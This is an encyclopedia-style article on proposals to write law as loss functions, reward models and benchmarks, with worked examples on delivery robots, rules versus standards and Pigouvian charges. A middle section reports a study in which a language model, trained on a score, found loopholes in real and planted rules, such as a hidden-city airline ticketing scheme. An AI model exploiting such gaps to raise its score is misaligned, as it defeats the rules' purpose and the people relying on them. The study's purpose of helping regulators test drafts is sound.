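# Differentiable regulation: replacing statutes and agency rules with loss functions, reward models and benchmarks

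## Statutes, agency rules, and the proposal to write law as something to be optimised

Differentiable regulation refers to a family of proposals for how government might write law once machines do much of what the law governs. Today a legislature or agency publishes text, which people read and lawyers argue over. Under these proposals it would also state its aims in a form that a computer can optimise or a tester can score. This could be a formula for how bad each outcome is, a model of how a careful official would judge an act, or a fixed set of tests. The proposals come from law, economics and AI policy, and they differ on how much existing law to keep.

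The term "differentiable regulation" is not established in law or AI policy, and it is unclear who coined it. Writers who developed the underlying ideas used other names, such as "algorithmic regulation" and "artificially intelligent regulation".

### How a statute becomes an agency rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Because this is hard to do often, many statutes state a broad aim and leave the detail to an agency. *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (Cuéllar and Huq, 2022) gives a safe workplace and a tolerable level of emissions as examples of such aims, which regulators then have to turn into specific requirements.

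Suppose Congress ordered a transport agency to keep delivery robots from endangering people on pavements. The agency would set the binding details by rulemaking, usually through the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency first publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone, from a robot manufacturer to a blind pedestrian, may then send written comments, and agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. The agency has to consider the comments, respond to the significant points, and publish the final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House also reviews the most important drafts. Those harmed by the final rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded the statute or reasoned arbitrarily. To amend the rule, the agency generally has to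 repeat the procedure.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American response to the 2008 financial crisis, runs to 848 pages and calls for more than 400 further rulemakings. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly estimates that the regulations will eventually total up to 30,000 pages.

Notice and comment also depends on the text staying the same long enough for people to comment on it. A requirement that is automatically recalculated every week fits this process badly, and Cuéllar and Huq warn that the norms governing the Federal Register may make it hard to put a changing algorithm into a federal regulation.

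### Rules and standards

American lawyers use "rule" for anything this procedure produces. Legal theorists use the word more narrowly, for a requirement whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as "no delivery robot may exceed 6 km/h on a pavement". They contrast it with a standard, such as "operators must take reasonable care", whose content a judge or official settles afterwards. An agency rule can therefore contain a standard, and many do.

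In the classic economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asked when the cost of working out what the law requires is incurred. With a rule, the lawmaker bears that cost at the start, by studying the problem and choosing the number. With a standard, the lawmaker avoids it, but every operator who wants to comply has to guess what "reasonable" will mean, and every court has to decide.

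Whether a precise rule is worth writing then depends largely on how often the law applies. Suppose a speed limit costs $2 million more to produce than a vague duty of care, because the agency must run trials and hold hearings. If each application of the duty costs operators and courts $500 more than checking the limit, the limit becomes cheaper after 4,000 applications. In general, if *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving each time someone applies it, and *n* the number of applications, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* exceeds *F*. Pavement robots that make thousands of trips a day would quickly justify a rule, but a robot that crosses a frozen harbour once in ten years would not.

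The choice between a rule and a standard also affects behaviour. Kaplow observes that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a standard gets its content only after they have acted. Under a standard, some operators will guess wrong, and cautious ones may keep to walking pace for fear of a lawsuit. However, his comparison assumes that the costs of compliance are common knowledge. When only the operator knows them, a standard allows strategic behaviour that a fixed limit rules out.

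Rules are often criticised as crude. A 6 km/h limit slows a robot on an empty street at three in the morning and allows it the same speed through a crowd at a school gate. Kaplow attributes this crudeness to the rule's simplicity, which he separates from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, with different limits for different hours, crowds and weather. Most rules have stayed simple because detailed ones take more work to draft and to consult on the street. Software could reduce both kinds of work, and much of the case for machine-readable law starts from that possibility.

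### Loss functions, gradients, reward models and benchmarks

A loss function is a formula that gives each outcome a number for how bad it is, which an optimiser tries to make small. Take a robot on a one-kilometre trip, and an agency that cares about delay and danger. The agency charges one point for each minute the trip takes. For danger it charges 0.24 times the square of the speed in km/h, on the ground that the energy of a collision grows with the square of speed. At speed *v* the trip takes 60/*v* minutes, so the loss is

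*L*(*v*) = 60/*v* + 0.24*v*²

This comes to 18.84 points at 4 km/h, 18 at 5 km/h and 18.64 at 6 km/h. The best speed under this formula is 5 km/h. The numbers 1 and 0.24 are the objective weights, which set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. If the agency doubled the weight on danger, the best speed would fall to just under 4 km/h. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of other people's time a given amount of danger is worth, because the weights can't be derived from physics.

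The gradient is the slope of the loss. *Differentiable Control Problems* (2019), a tutorial from the machine-learning software project Flux, explains it as a way to work out how changing an input will affect the output. At 6 km/h the slope of the robot's loss is about +1.2, so going slightly faster increases the loss and the software should slow the robot down. At 4 km/h it is about −1.8, so the software should speed the robot up. An optimiser that repeatedly takes small steps downhill arrives at 5 km/h without anyone having solved the equation. Engineers call this gradient descent. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) describes how neural networks learn in the same way. The network contains many adjustable numbers, the loss measures its average error on a set of examples, and the procedure shifts the numbers to reduce that error.

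Speed is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm the regulator cares about. Ordinary law also relies on proxies. *The governance misspecification problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses vocabulary from AI safety to describe cases where a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. A 6 km/h limit that leaves the school-gate crowd in danger would be a small example.

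Some of what makes a robot tolerable on a pavement is hard to put into a formula, such as not cutting in front of pushchairs or hovering behind slow walkers. A reward model learns from human judgements to score conduct it has not seen before. Higher scores are better, unlike with a loss. The agency might show inspectors pairs of video clips, ask which robot behaved better, and train the model on their answers. The model could then score a million trips that no inspector watched.

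A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare or approve AI systems. For the robot, it could be 500 simulated streets, and any machine that completes at least 490 of them without forcing a pedestrian to step aside would get a licence. The benchmark only records whether the robot passes, and need not specify how it should steer.

### Two senses of "differentiable"

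In the strict sense, a function is differentiable if it has a slope at every point, so that a small change in conduct changes the penalty slightly. The loss function above meets this definition at any speed greater than zero. An ordinary fine, such as $200 for exceeding 6 km/h, is not differentiable because the penalty is zero up to the limit, then jumps to $200 and stays there. At 5 km/h, the slope is zero and doesn't indicate to an optimiser that the limit is near. At 9 km/h, the slope is also zero, since slowing to 8 would not reduce the fine, so the optimiser has no signal to slow down. The HEP Software Foundation's *Differentiable Computing*, written for particle physicists, explains that gradient descent works only on an objective whose gradient a computer can calculate.

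The difficulty is smaller than it looks. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) studies allocation rules that a computer tunes by gradient descent, where a small change in a rule's settings can likewise flip the decision. It proves that the expected loss, averaged over chance variation in the circumstances, has a slope at all but a negligible set of points for the losses in question. Similarly, the robot's real speed varies around the speed its operator sets, so the probability of breaking the limit and the expected fine both rise smoothly as the setting approaches 6 km/h. Optimisers can also work without gradients, by trial and error, but more slowly. Flux reports that its gradient-based controllers trained orders of magnitude faster than black-box reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method it used for comparison.

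In the loose sense, "differentiable" means only that machine learning can improve conduct against the measure. Most of the proposals need only this. A benchmark with a pass mark is a step function, like the fine, but a developer can still train a system, test it, and retrain it until it passes. The same is true of schemes in which government sets a target outcome and leaves the method to others. Reward models fall between the strict and loose senses, because the model itself usually has gradients, but there is no formula for how the robot's decision affects what happens on the street and so what appears in the inspector's video.

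Proposals that write the penalty as a smooth loss function are "differentiable" in the strict sense. So is some engineering work that uses the word "regulation" but isn't about law. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) define an AI system's risk as the expected value of a loss function for harm, and adjust the system's components by gradient steps to keep that risk within a budget. *CENTRY* is a technical monitor, and someone else has to supply the measure of harm and the size of the budget, which are the parts legislators would fight over.

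### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor is O'Reilly's 2013 chapter *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, in the collection *Beyond Transparency*. He began with regulation in the engineer's sense, as when a car's electronics regulate the mix of fuel and air. He argued that such systems have four features: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, algorithms that adjust as data come in, and periodic checks on whether the algorithms themselves are right. He suggested that law could work the same way. Statutes would specify "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits", and agencies would treat the regulations under them as programmers treat code, changing them whenever they failed to achieve those outcomes.

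O'Reilly's favourite model was Google's search team, which changed the ranking for everyone at once when it found a new kind of spam. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, used algorithms to flag hedge funds with suspiciously good returns, but then investigated and negotiated case by case. Google also had tens of thousands of people rate whether searches had found what they were looking for, and adjusted its algorithms when too many said no, which is close to a reward model. O'Reilly also imagined a speed limit that changes with traffic and weather, since the goal is safety rather than low speed.

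O'Reilly used central banking as his example from government because, he said, its desired outcomes are clear and most people accept them. Those outcomes are less clear than he suggested, since Congress has given the Federal Reserve goals for both employment and prices without saying how much of one to trade for the other, leaving its officials to choose the weights. His claim that passenger ratings protect taxi customers better than "any amount of government regulation" rests on users' experience, not a measured comparison, and passenger ratings reveal little about the danger to other people, such as a cyclist the driver nearly hit. The critic Evgeny Morozov, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, described the plan as replacing rigid rules with "fluid and personalized feedback loops generated by gadget-wielding customers". O'Reilly himself worried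 about privacy and about officials reusing data they had collected for another purpose. He wanted the data to be open to audit, and he wanted governments to test such systems against their original goal as well as the current code.

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett later proposed the microdirective, an instruction that a machine computes for one person in one situation, and Cuéllar and Huq considered statutes and regulations that contain a learning algorithm as part of the law itself. More recent essays address how to govern AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark doubt that text-based statutes, regulations and court decisions can establish adequate controls on AI systems, and propose that licensed private regulators compete to meet goals that government sets. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, would rely less on liability law and more on constraints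 that software can prove an AI system obeys. Such a proof either holds or fails, so it provides no gradient for optimisation.

Andrea Dean of Georgetown, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dean on Performance-Based AI Governance* (2026), opposes what she calls "performance-based AI governance". This means approving AI systems on technical performance, such as accuracy or robustness, rather than on their institutional purpose or legitimacy. Her case studies include benchmarks for large language models.

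### Two ideas that people confuse with it

Programmers can already translate existing rules into software without changing the law's content. A manufacturer does this when it writes the 6 km/h limit into a robot's control code, as does a benefits office when it puts its eligibility criteria into a web form. AI greatly extends this practice without changing its nature. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance makes it less important to tidy up inefficient American cybersecurity rules, which is nearly the opposite of asking government to restate them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want AI agents in high-stakes settings to obey existing human law. In the optimisation proposals, by contrast, the formula, model or test would itself carry legal force, or at least decide who has complied. The boundary is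 not sharp, and Cuéllar and Huq describe a continuum from an agency using AI to review its enforcement priorities to a statute that defines a bank's duty as a particular updating function.

Differentiable regulation can also be confused with the regulation of AI by ordinary law. Lodge and Mennicken (2017), in *Regulation of and by algorithm in public services*, distinguish regulation *of* algorithms from regulation *by* algorithm. Regulation *of* algorithms is a large field. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, reports that American state legislatures had seen more than 1,000 bills to regulate AI by mid-2025, and that the European Union modelled its original AI Act proposal on familiar product-safety law. These are ordinary statutes about AI. Regulation *by* algorithm changes the form of the law, and its subject need not be AI; it could be factory emissions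 or parking. A law that required every delivery robot to pass a government benchmark would be both.

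## Why advanced AI might break statutes and rulemaking

The case for writing law in a new form usually starts from the claim that the present form is too brittle. A brittle law works for the cases its drafters pictured and fails on the ones they didn't. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures and agencies can amend the law.
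2. A statute has to define what it covers, and the right categories for AI are still shifting.
3. AI systems find loopholes faster than drafters can close them.
4. Legislators wrote existing laws expecting that most breaches would go unpunished, and AI will end that.
5. Therefore the fault lies in the form of law, and faster or better-funded lawmaking would not cure it.

The conclusion goes much further than the premises support. If a larger budget or a quicker procedure were enough, loss functions and reward models would be unnecessary.

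### How fast AI changes and how fast law does

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months.

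The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, had a further year. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow about twentyfold during the 16-month delay for the first group.

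The doubling time is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blogger could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

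However, laws go out of date at different rates, which can't be inferred from a doubling time for software tasks. A ban on rejecting job applicants because of their race is no weaker when the screening software can also program for a week unaided. Laws that contain a number tied to the technology age fastest. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, a state-of-the-art system. The governor had already vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill.

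The European delay is also weaker evidence than it looks. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 largely because the technical standards that firms were supposed to follow weren't ready. Those standards are the most measurable part of the scheme and the closest to a benchmark. The amendment took about eight months, which is quick for the EU but still more than two doublings. Laws that name a technology or a threshold do change more slowly than AI, but a government that switched to benchmarks would still have to write the benchmarks in time.

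### Categories that keep shifting

In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), the economist Samuel Hammond argues against comprehensive AI statutes at a technological turning point, because the basic list of things to regulate is still changing. The shift from predictive AI, which might estimate whether a borrower will repay, to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, illustrates his point. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that policymakers spent a decade building their tools around features of predictive AI, many of which are less relevant to generative systems. The two differ in how developers train them, what they produce, and how many companies stand between the developer and the user. An auditor can compare a lending model's predictions with who later repaid, but a chatbot that both drafts wills and debugs websites has no single error rate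 to measure.

Drafters can leave some definitions open. The EU's AI Act gives a regulator, the AI Office, wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk". But the Act fixes the model as the thing to regulate, rather than the company that makes it. Winter and Bullock report that this has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a modified model is a new model with its own duties or a version of the old one.

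A loss function would not escape this problem, because someone has to define its variables. If the penalty depends on "incidents per model", the European argument about what a model is applies to the formula too. A benchmark likewise needs a definition of which systems must take it. Lawmakers can avoid much of the trouble by defining the harm instead of the technology, since "a pedestrian suffered a broken leg" will mean the same in ten years. But an ordinary statute can do that too, for instance by making operators pay for every injury their robots cause. Shifting categories are therefore a reason to regulate outcomes, whether in words or in a formula.

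Hammond would use compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training, as a temporary measure to identify the leading laboratories for safety testing and disclosure. He would combine this targeted regulation with deregulation across most other sectors.

### Loopholes

People were good at finding loopholes long before AI, but AI could make finding them cheaper, since it used to take expensive lawyers and engineers. When the Treaty of Versailles limited the tonnage of German warships, Germany built the "pocket battleship", which had heavy guns on a small hull. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips above a certain interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall below the limit. The government tightened the limit in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, and in 2025 the government required a license to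 export it to China.

The most direct test so far is an experiment by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes had been discovered and later closed, including the American rule on when company insiders may sell shares, and removed the amendments that had closed them. They gave a language model the older text and a scoring scheme for outcomes and asked it for a plan, but never told it to look for loopholes. A second model predicted the plan's results in a simulated version of the institution and scored them. Reinforcement learning then trained the first model to produce higher-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the system added a patch forbidding it, and later plans that broke any patch received no reward.

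Liu and colleagues also built 20 settings with planted loopholes and rewrote them as 20 fictional worlds. They compared the trained model with three methods that made the same number of attempts without training. The figures below give the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
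| Many independent attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the latest patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53% | 52% | 59% |

In one setting, the model played an airline passenger trying to reach a city cheaply. It planned to use "hidden-city" ticketing, which means booking a cheaper flight that connects at the real destination and skipping the last leg. It also planned to carry only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final stop, and not to link frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten restrictions that Liu and colleagues had removed.

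The 54% result matters more for law than the headline 61%, because it came from a model that was given no extra training and simply tried many times. Much of the ability was therefore already available to anyone willing to pay for the attempts. The real loopholes were public knowledge, so some may have been in the model's original training data, but that can't explain how it found about half of the planted ones. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a small open-weight system well behind the best available in late 2026, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

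When Liu and colleagues ran five of the settings for 100 rounds instead of 10, new loopholes kept appearing despite the patches. Many reused an old trick, reworded to satisfy the latest patch. Scores had mostly peaked early, though, and many later loopholes scored low, which suggests that the patches limited the gains. A model also wrote the patches, and many blocked a particular phrase or score but left the underlying mechanism alone. An experienced drafter might do better. The experiment had no human reviewers, and its courts and agencies were simulated, so it doesn't show how fast real loopholes would multiply.

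These results weaken the case for replacing statutes with formulas. The model was given a scoring scheme as well as legal text, and training pushed its score up. A regulator that published a loss function would give every firm the same kind of scoring scheme. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the score by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found about the same share overall. The warship and chip limits were also precise numbers.

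Regulators also have advantages. They write the rules on who may challenge a decision and before which tribunal. They can require a licence for an activity and forbid anything the licence doesn't permit, which leaves less room for creative compliance. Tax authorities already rely on general anti-avoidance rules, which let a court judge a transaction by its substance rather than its form. A well-funded government can also spend months testing a draft with the best available models before anyone outside sees it. Liu and colleagues suggest this use, although they want legal experts to check the model's findings. Their model found more than half of the gaps that had previously come to light only after someone exploited them.

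Most of these advantages depend on governments using them. Private firms adopt new tools faster and work out their schemes in private, while agencies publish their drafts. A firm may need only one gap, and the law contains many, some of which have survived only because looking for them was too expensive. Regulators could probably stay ahead in a few high-stakes fields where they license the participants and test their drafts, but they are much less likely to manage this for the entire tax code.

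### Laws written for imperfect enforcement

Another of Hammond's theses is that existing laws and regulations assume imperfect enforcement. FairPlay's chief executive makes a similar point in *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement*, a TechRadar opinion piece about what happens when authorities can detect almost every infraction, from minor tax evasion upwards.

If the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one speeding driver in 500, the expected fine is 40 cents a trip. If cameras and software caught every speeding driver, the expected fine would rise to $200, a 500-fold increase that no legislator voted for. A legislature that preferred the old level of deterrence could restore it by cutting the fine to 40 cents. Doing this across thousands of laws would take a lot of work, but it would change only the numbers in the statutes and leave their form intact.

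Imperfect enforcement lowers the average penalty, but it also leaves room for discretion. A police officer who sees a car 2 km/h over the limit on an empty road usually lets it go. Software that fines every breach removes that discretion, and a flat fine penalizes harmless breaches as much as dangerous ones. A penalty that rose smoothly with speed and traffic could restore some of that distinction. Of the four premises, this one best supports a new form of law.

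Near-perfect enforcement is uncertain, because agencies would have to buy the systems, and courts and voters would have to tolerate the surveillance. AI may also make the law cheaper to obey, by automating compliance, as well as cheaper to evade. Better enforcement could increase demand for loopholes, because a lawful way around a law would become more valuable if software caught every breach of its wording.

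### From four premises to a new form of law

If all four premises were true, they would show that lawmakers working at today's speed and with today's staff will regulate AI badly. To conclude that the form of law is at fault, one would also have to show that the same statutes and rules would fail even with faster or more capable institutions.

Hammond instead thinks government bureaucracies need "firmware-level" reforms, meaning changes to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. He also thinks Congress will need to legislate at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Both remedies would produce more conventional statutes and rules, and produce them faster. He expects the rapid spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning to be enough to destabilise most American institutions.

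California offered a counterexample in November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

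Banning Waymo from California freeways took six days. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV did this by modifying Waymo's existing deployment permit. It needed no new statute or formula. Officials applied "imminent hazard", which is what legal theorists call a standard, even though Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

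Rulemaking in the same agency was much slower. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains proposed rules for driverless vehicles, dates from April 2025. The new rules were approved about a year later, on 28 April 2026, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). But one of them lets officials act within minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can now send an electronic request for a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and that a company whose cars don't comply risks losing its permit.

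The ban came too late to prevent a repeat. The DMV said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, and this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state that year. California also had advantages that regulators of other AI systems often lack. Waymo needed a permit, everyone knew who operated the cars, and one of the mistakes circulated on video. An anonymous user running a downloaded model on rented computers has no permit that a regulator could modify. The episode therefore shows that ordinary administration is not always too slow for AI, but it is weak evidence about AI that is hard to see or trace.

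### The common law as it stands

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, accepts that technology changes faster than legislators can respond and concludes that they should stop trying to keep up. He would rely on general-purpose law, much of it common law that judges have built up case by case. It already covers negligence, fraud and broken contracts, whatever technology is involved. A court can ask whether a robot's operator took reasonable care, just as it once asked whether a cart driver did.

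Dickinson argues that new technology tends to produce wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation, a pattern he traces back to the printing press. Legislators act before they know enough, and the largest companies have the strongest incentive to shape the result. He cites, for example, a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Among the major platforms' small competitors, Bluesky left the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. He also describes "ossification", in which rulemaking acquires so many procedural steps that agencies avoid it and issue informal guidance instead, which is less open and accountable.

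His argument counters two of the premises. A general duty of care contains no definition of "AI model" that could go out of date, and it has few of the precise boundaries that loophole-hunters look for. The argument also counts against the optimisation proposals, because the companies that lobby over statutes would lobby over objective weights too.

Courts act after the harm, and a two-year lawsuit would span nearly seven of METR's doublings. That delay may not matter much for a bruised pedestrian, since the principle the court sets will also apply to later robots, but it matters a great deal if the harm is too large for any defendant to pay for. Courts also handle novel arguments best when few people make them, and AI could help thousands of firms produce plausible new defences at the same time. Dickinson's case for relying on courts is therefore strongest for familiar, moderate harms, which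 make up much of what AI systems will do wrong.

### Building capacity and waiting

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They argue that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody yet knows what rules it would need, and that competent institutions take years to build.

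Most of their measures concern information. They would require AI companies to report safety information privately to government and publish the less sensitive parts, and would protect employees who warn officials of dangers. Governments would also test models themselves and support independent testers. The burden can be very light. They estimate that a federal reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months.

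Winter and Bullock also propose ways to address brittleness without a new form of law. Legislatures could let agencies define terms such as "frontier model" and update the definitions regularly. Lawmakers could also pass "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when something specified happens, such as a model showing a dangerous capability. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and that giving agencies too much control over major questions can raise constitutional problems. They would limit the delegated powers and keep the agencies under political oversight.

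Their strategy relies on governments noticing when to act, and some of their own evidence is discouraging. They describe how the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at about 25% a year. Early reporting is meant to prevent such mistakes, but officials can have good data and still not act on it. The strategy therefore depends heavily on staff who understand the technology, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that regulators have the technical skill.

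### Using AI to speed up ordinary lawmaking

If AI makes firms faster, it could do the same for governments. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that connects the country's laws with court judgments and public services, tracks the effects of those laws and proposes amendments. The amendments would still be ordinary legal text. The government said the system could make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

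That figure was a forecast announced at the launch, so it can't count as a result. Measuring the office's results would require comparing how long similar laws took before and after it began work, and checking whether the faster ones needed more correction later.

Even a real saving of that size might not carry over to other countries. In the Emirates, the cabinet and the rulers make federal law, and the partly elected Federal National Council only advises. AI can shorten research and drafting anywhere, but American agencies also have to go through notice and comment. Some of that delay is optional, since the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, sometimes issues a rule first and takes comments afterwards. The rest gives people time to object to a rule before it binds them, and faster drafting would not remove it.

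### Constraints that software can prove

Omohundro wants to change the form of law by replacing much of liability with provable contracts. He doubts that liability, which makes people pay only after they cause harm, would deter very capable AI. Under a provable contract, a system could take a controlled action only after supplying a mathematical proof that the action meets agreed conditions. Secure hardware would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed.

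Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple, trustworthy program can check a proof that only a far more capable system could have produced. The regulator would therefore not have to outwit the AI it regulates. The speed of AI would also matter less, because the check would happen before each action instead of years afterwards.

The hard part is stating the conditions. Engineers could plausibly prove that a delivery robot's motor controller never commands a speed above 6 km/h. To prove that the robot never endangers a pedestrian, they would need a mathematical description of pedestrians, icy kerbs and failing sensors, and the proof would hold only where that description was accurate. If a condition left something out, the robot could satisfy it and still hurt someone. Provable contracts therefore suit narrow limits on what a machine may do, such as where it may go or which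 computers it may run on, but they can't determine how much one person should be delayed to reduce another's risk.

### What the new form would add

These alternatives address much of the problem, and they can be combined. A country could keep its common law, license dangerous systems, hire better regulators and use AI for drafting, without writing any loss functions. The four premises do not rule this out, so they do not show that a new form of law is needed in general.

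A narrower version of the argument survives, which is that a charge on measured harm can outlast a ban when firms change their conduct. A ban has to describe the conduct it forbids, whereas the charge applies to any conduct that causes the harm. If a city charged operators for every minute their robots delayed pedestrians, the charge would cover robots that blocked the pavement as well as any unforeseen behaviour that caused delay, and the council would not have to amend the rule. This advantage grows as conduct changes faster, and the first three premises predict faster change. It lasts only while the city can measure the delay honestly and has set a sensible price for it.

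## Loss functions: penalties that vary with the harm

When a fixed limit is backed by a fine, a company's penalty jumps as soon as it crosses the limit, as with the $200 speeding fine. A loss function used as law instead raises the penalty gradually as the harm increases. The simplest version is a charge equal to the harm.

### A cap and a charge on the same harm

Suppose a delivery company's robots delay pedestrians by *h* hundred hours a week. Sending out more robots causes more delay but brings in more money. In thousands of dollars a week, the company gains 10*h* − *h*²/2 and pedestrians lose *h*²/2. Another hundred hours of delay is then worth about 10 − *h* to the company and costs pedestrians about *h*. These amounts are equal at *h* = 5, which is the best level for the city as a whole.

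The city could cap delay at 5 and fine the company 50 for exceeding it. The company gains 37.5 at the cap. If it ignored the cap, it would choose a delay of 10, where its gain peaks at 50, but the fine would take all of that, so it obeys. The city could instead charge the company *h*²/2. The company would then keep 10*h* − *h*², which is highest at 5, so it would choose the same delay as under the cap.

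Now suppose better software raises the company's gain to 20*h* − *h*²/2. Under the cap, the company makes 87.5 by obeying and 150 by choosing *h* = 20 and paying the fine, so it pays the fine. Pedestrians then lose 200, as much as the company gains before the fine. Under the charge, the company chooses *h* = 10, the new best level, without the city having to amend anything.

The fine was too small. If the city enforced the cap strictly, for example by threatening to revoke the company's licence, delay would stay at 5, which is much better than 20 but still not the best level.

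A weakness of the charge is that the city may have misjudged the harm. For example, the robots might also push wheelchair users into the road, making the true damage *h*² instead of *h*²/2. The table shows net welfare (the company's gain minus the pedestrians' loss), with the resulting delay in brackets. Fines and charges cancel out because the city receives what the company pays.

| Situation | Best possible | Cap of 5, fine of 50 | Cap of 5, strictly enforced | Charge of *h*²/2 |
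|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gain | 25 (5) | 25 (5) | 25 (5) | 25 (5) |
| Higher gain | 100 (10) | 0 (20) | 75 (5) | 100 (10) |
| Higher gain, true damage *h*² | 66.7 (6.7) | −200 (20) | 62.5 (5) | 50 (10) |

In the last row, the strict cap beats the charge because it happens to hold delay close to the right level, while the charge lets the company double it. With the higher gain, the cap does better once the true damage is more than two-thirds above the city's estimate. The charge adapts by itself to changes in what the conduct is worth, which the company knows, but not to changes in the harm, which the city has to find out.

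### Prices, quantities and schedules

Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued that a tax equal to the harm makes a company bear the full social cost of what it does. For decades most of them thought this better than direct limits when the state does not know what it costs a company to reduce harm. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, unsettled that view. He compared a single fixed price with a single fixed quantity, and found that quantities are better if and only if benefits are more sharply curved than costs. His formula for the advantage of prices is

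Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2*C*″²

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the company's marginal cost, *C*″ is the curvature of the cost, and *B*″, which is negative, is the curvature of the benefit. For the robots, the benefit is a clear pavement and the cost is the money the company gives up to provide it. If the damage is *h*²/2, the two curvatures cancel, and prices and quantity limits work equally well. If the damage is *h*², the benefit is twice as curved, and a quantity limit works better.

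To see the sizes involved, suppose the company's gain is equally likely to be the original one or the higher one, and only the company knows which. The city has to commit itself beforehand. It can set the best single cap, or the best flat price per unit of delay, or charge a schedule equal to the damage. Average net welfare would be:

| True damage | Best cap | Best flat price | Charge equal to damage |
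|---|---|---|---|
| *h*²/2 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 62.5 |
| *h*² | 37.5 | 33.3 | 41.7 |

The cap and the flat price rank as Weitzman's formula predicts, but the schedule beats both. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) made this point in reply to Weitzman in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*. The argument for caps holds only if the tax rate must stay constant while the harm does not rise at a constant rate. A regulator can instead publish the whole schedule, which takes less information than setting a good cap. The schedule depends only on the harm, while a good cap also depends on the range of costs companies might face.

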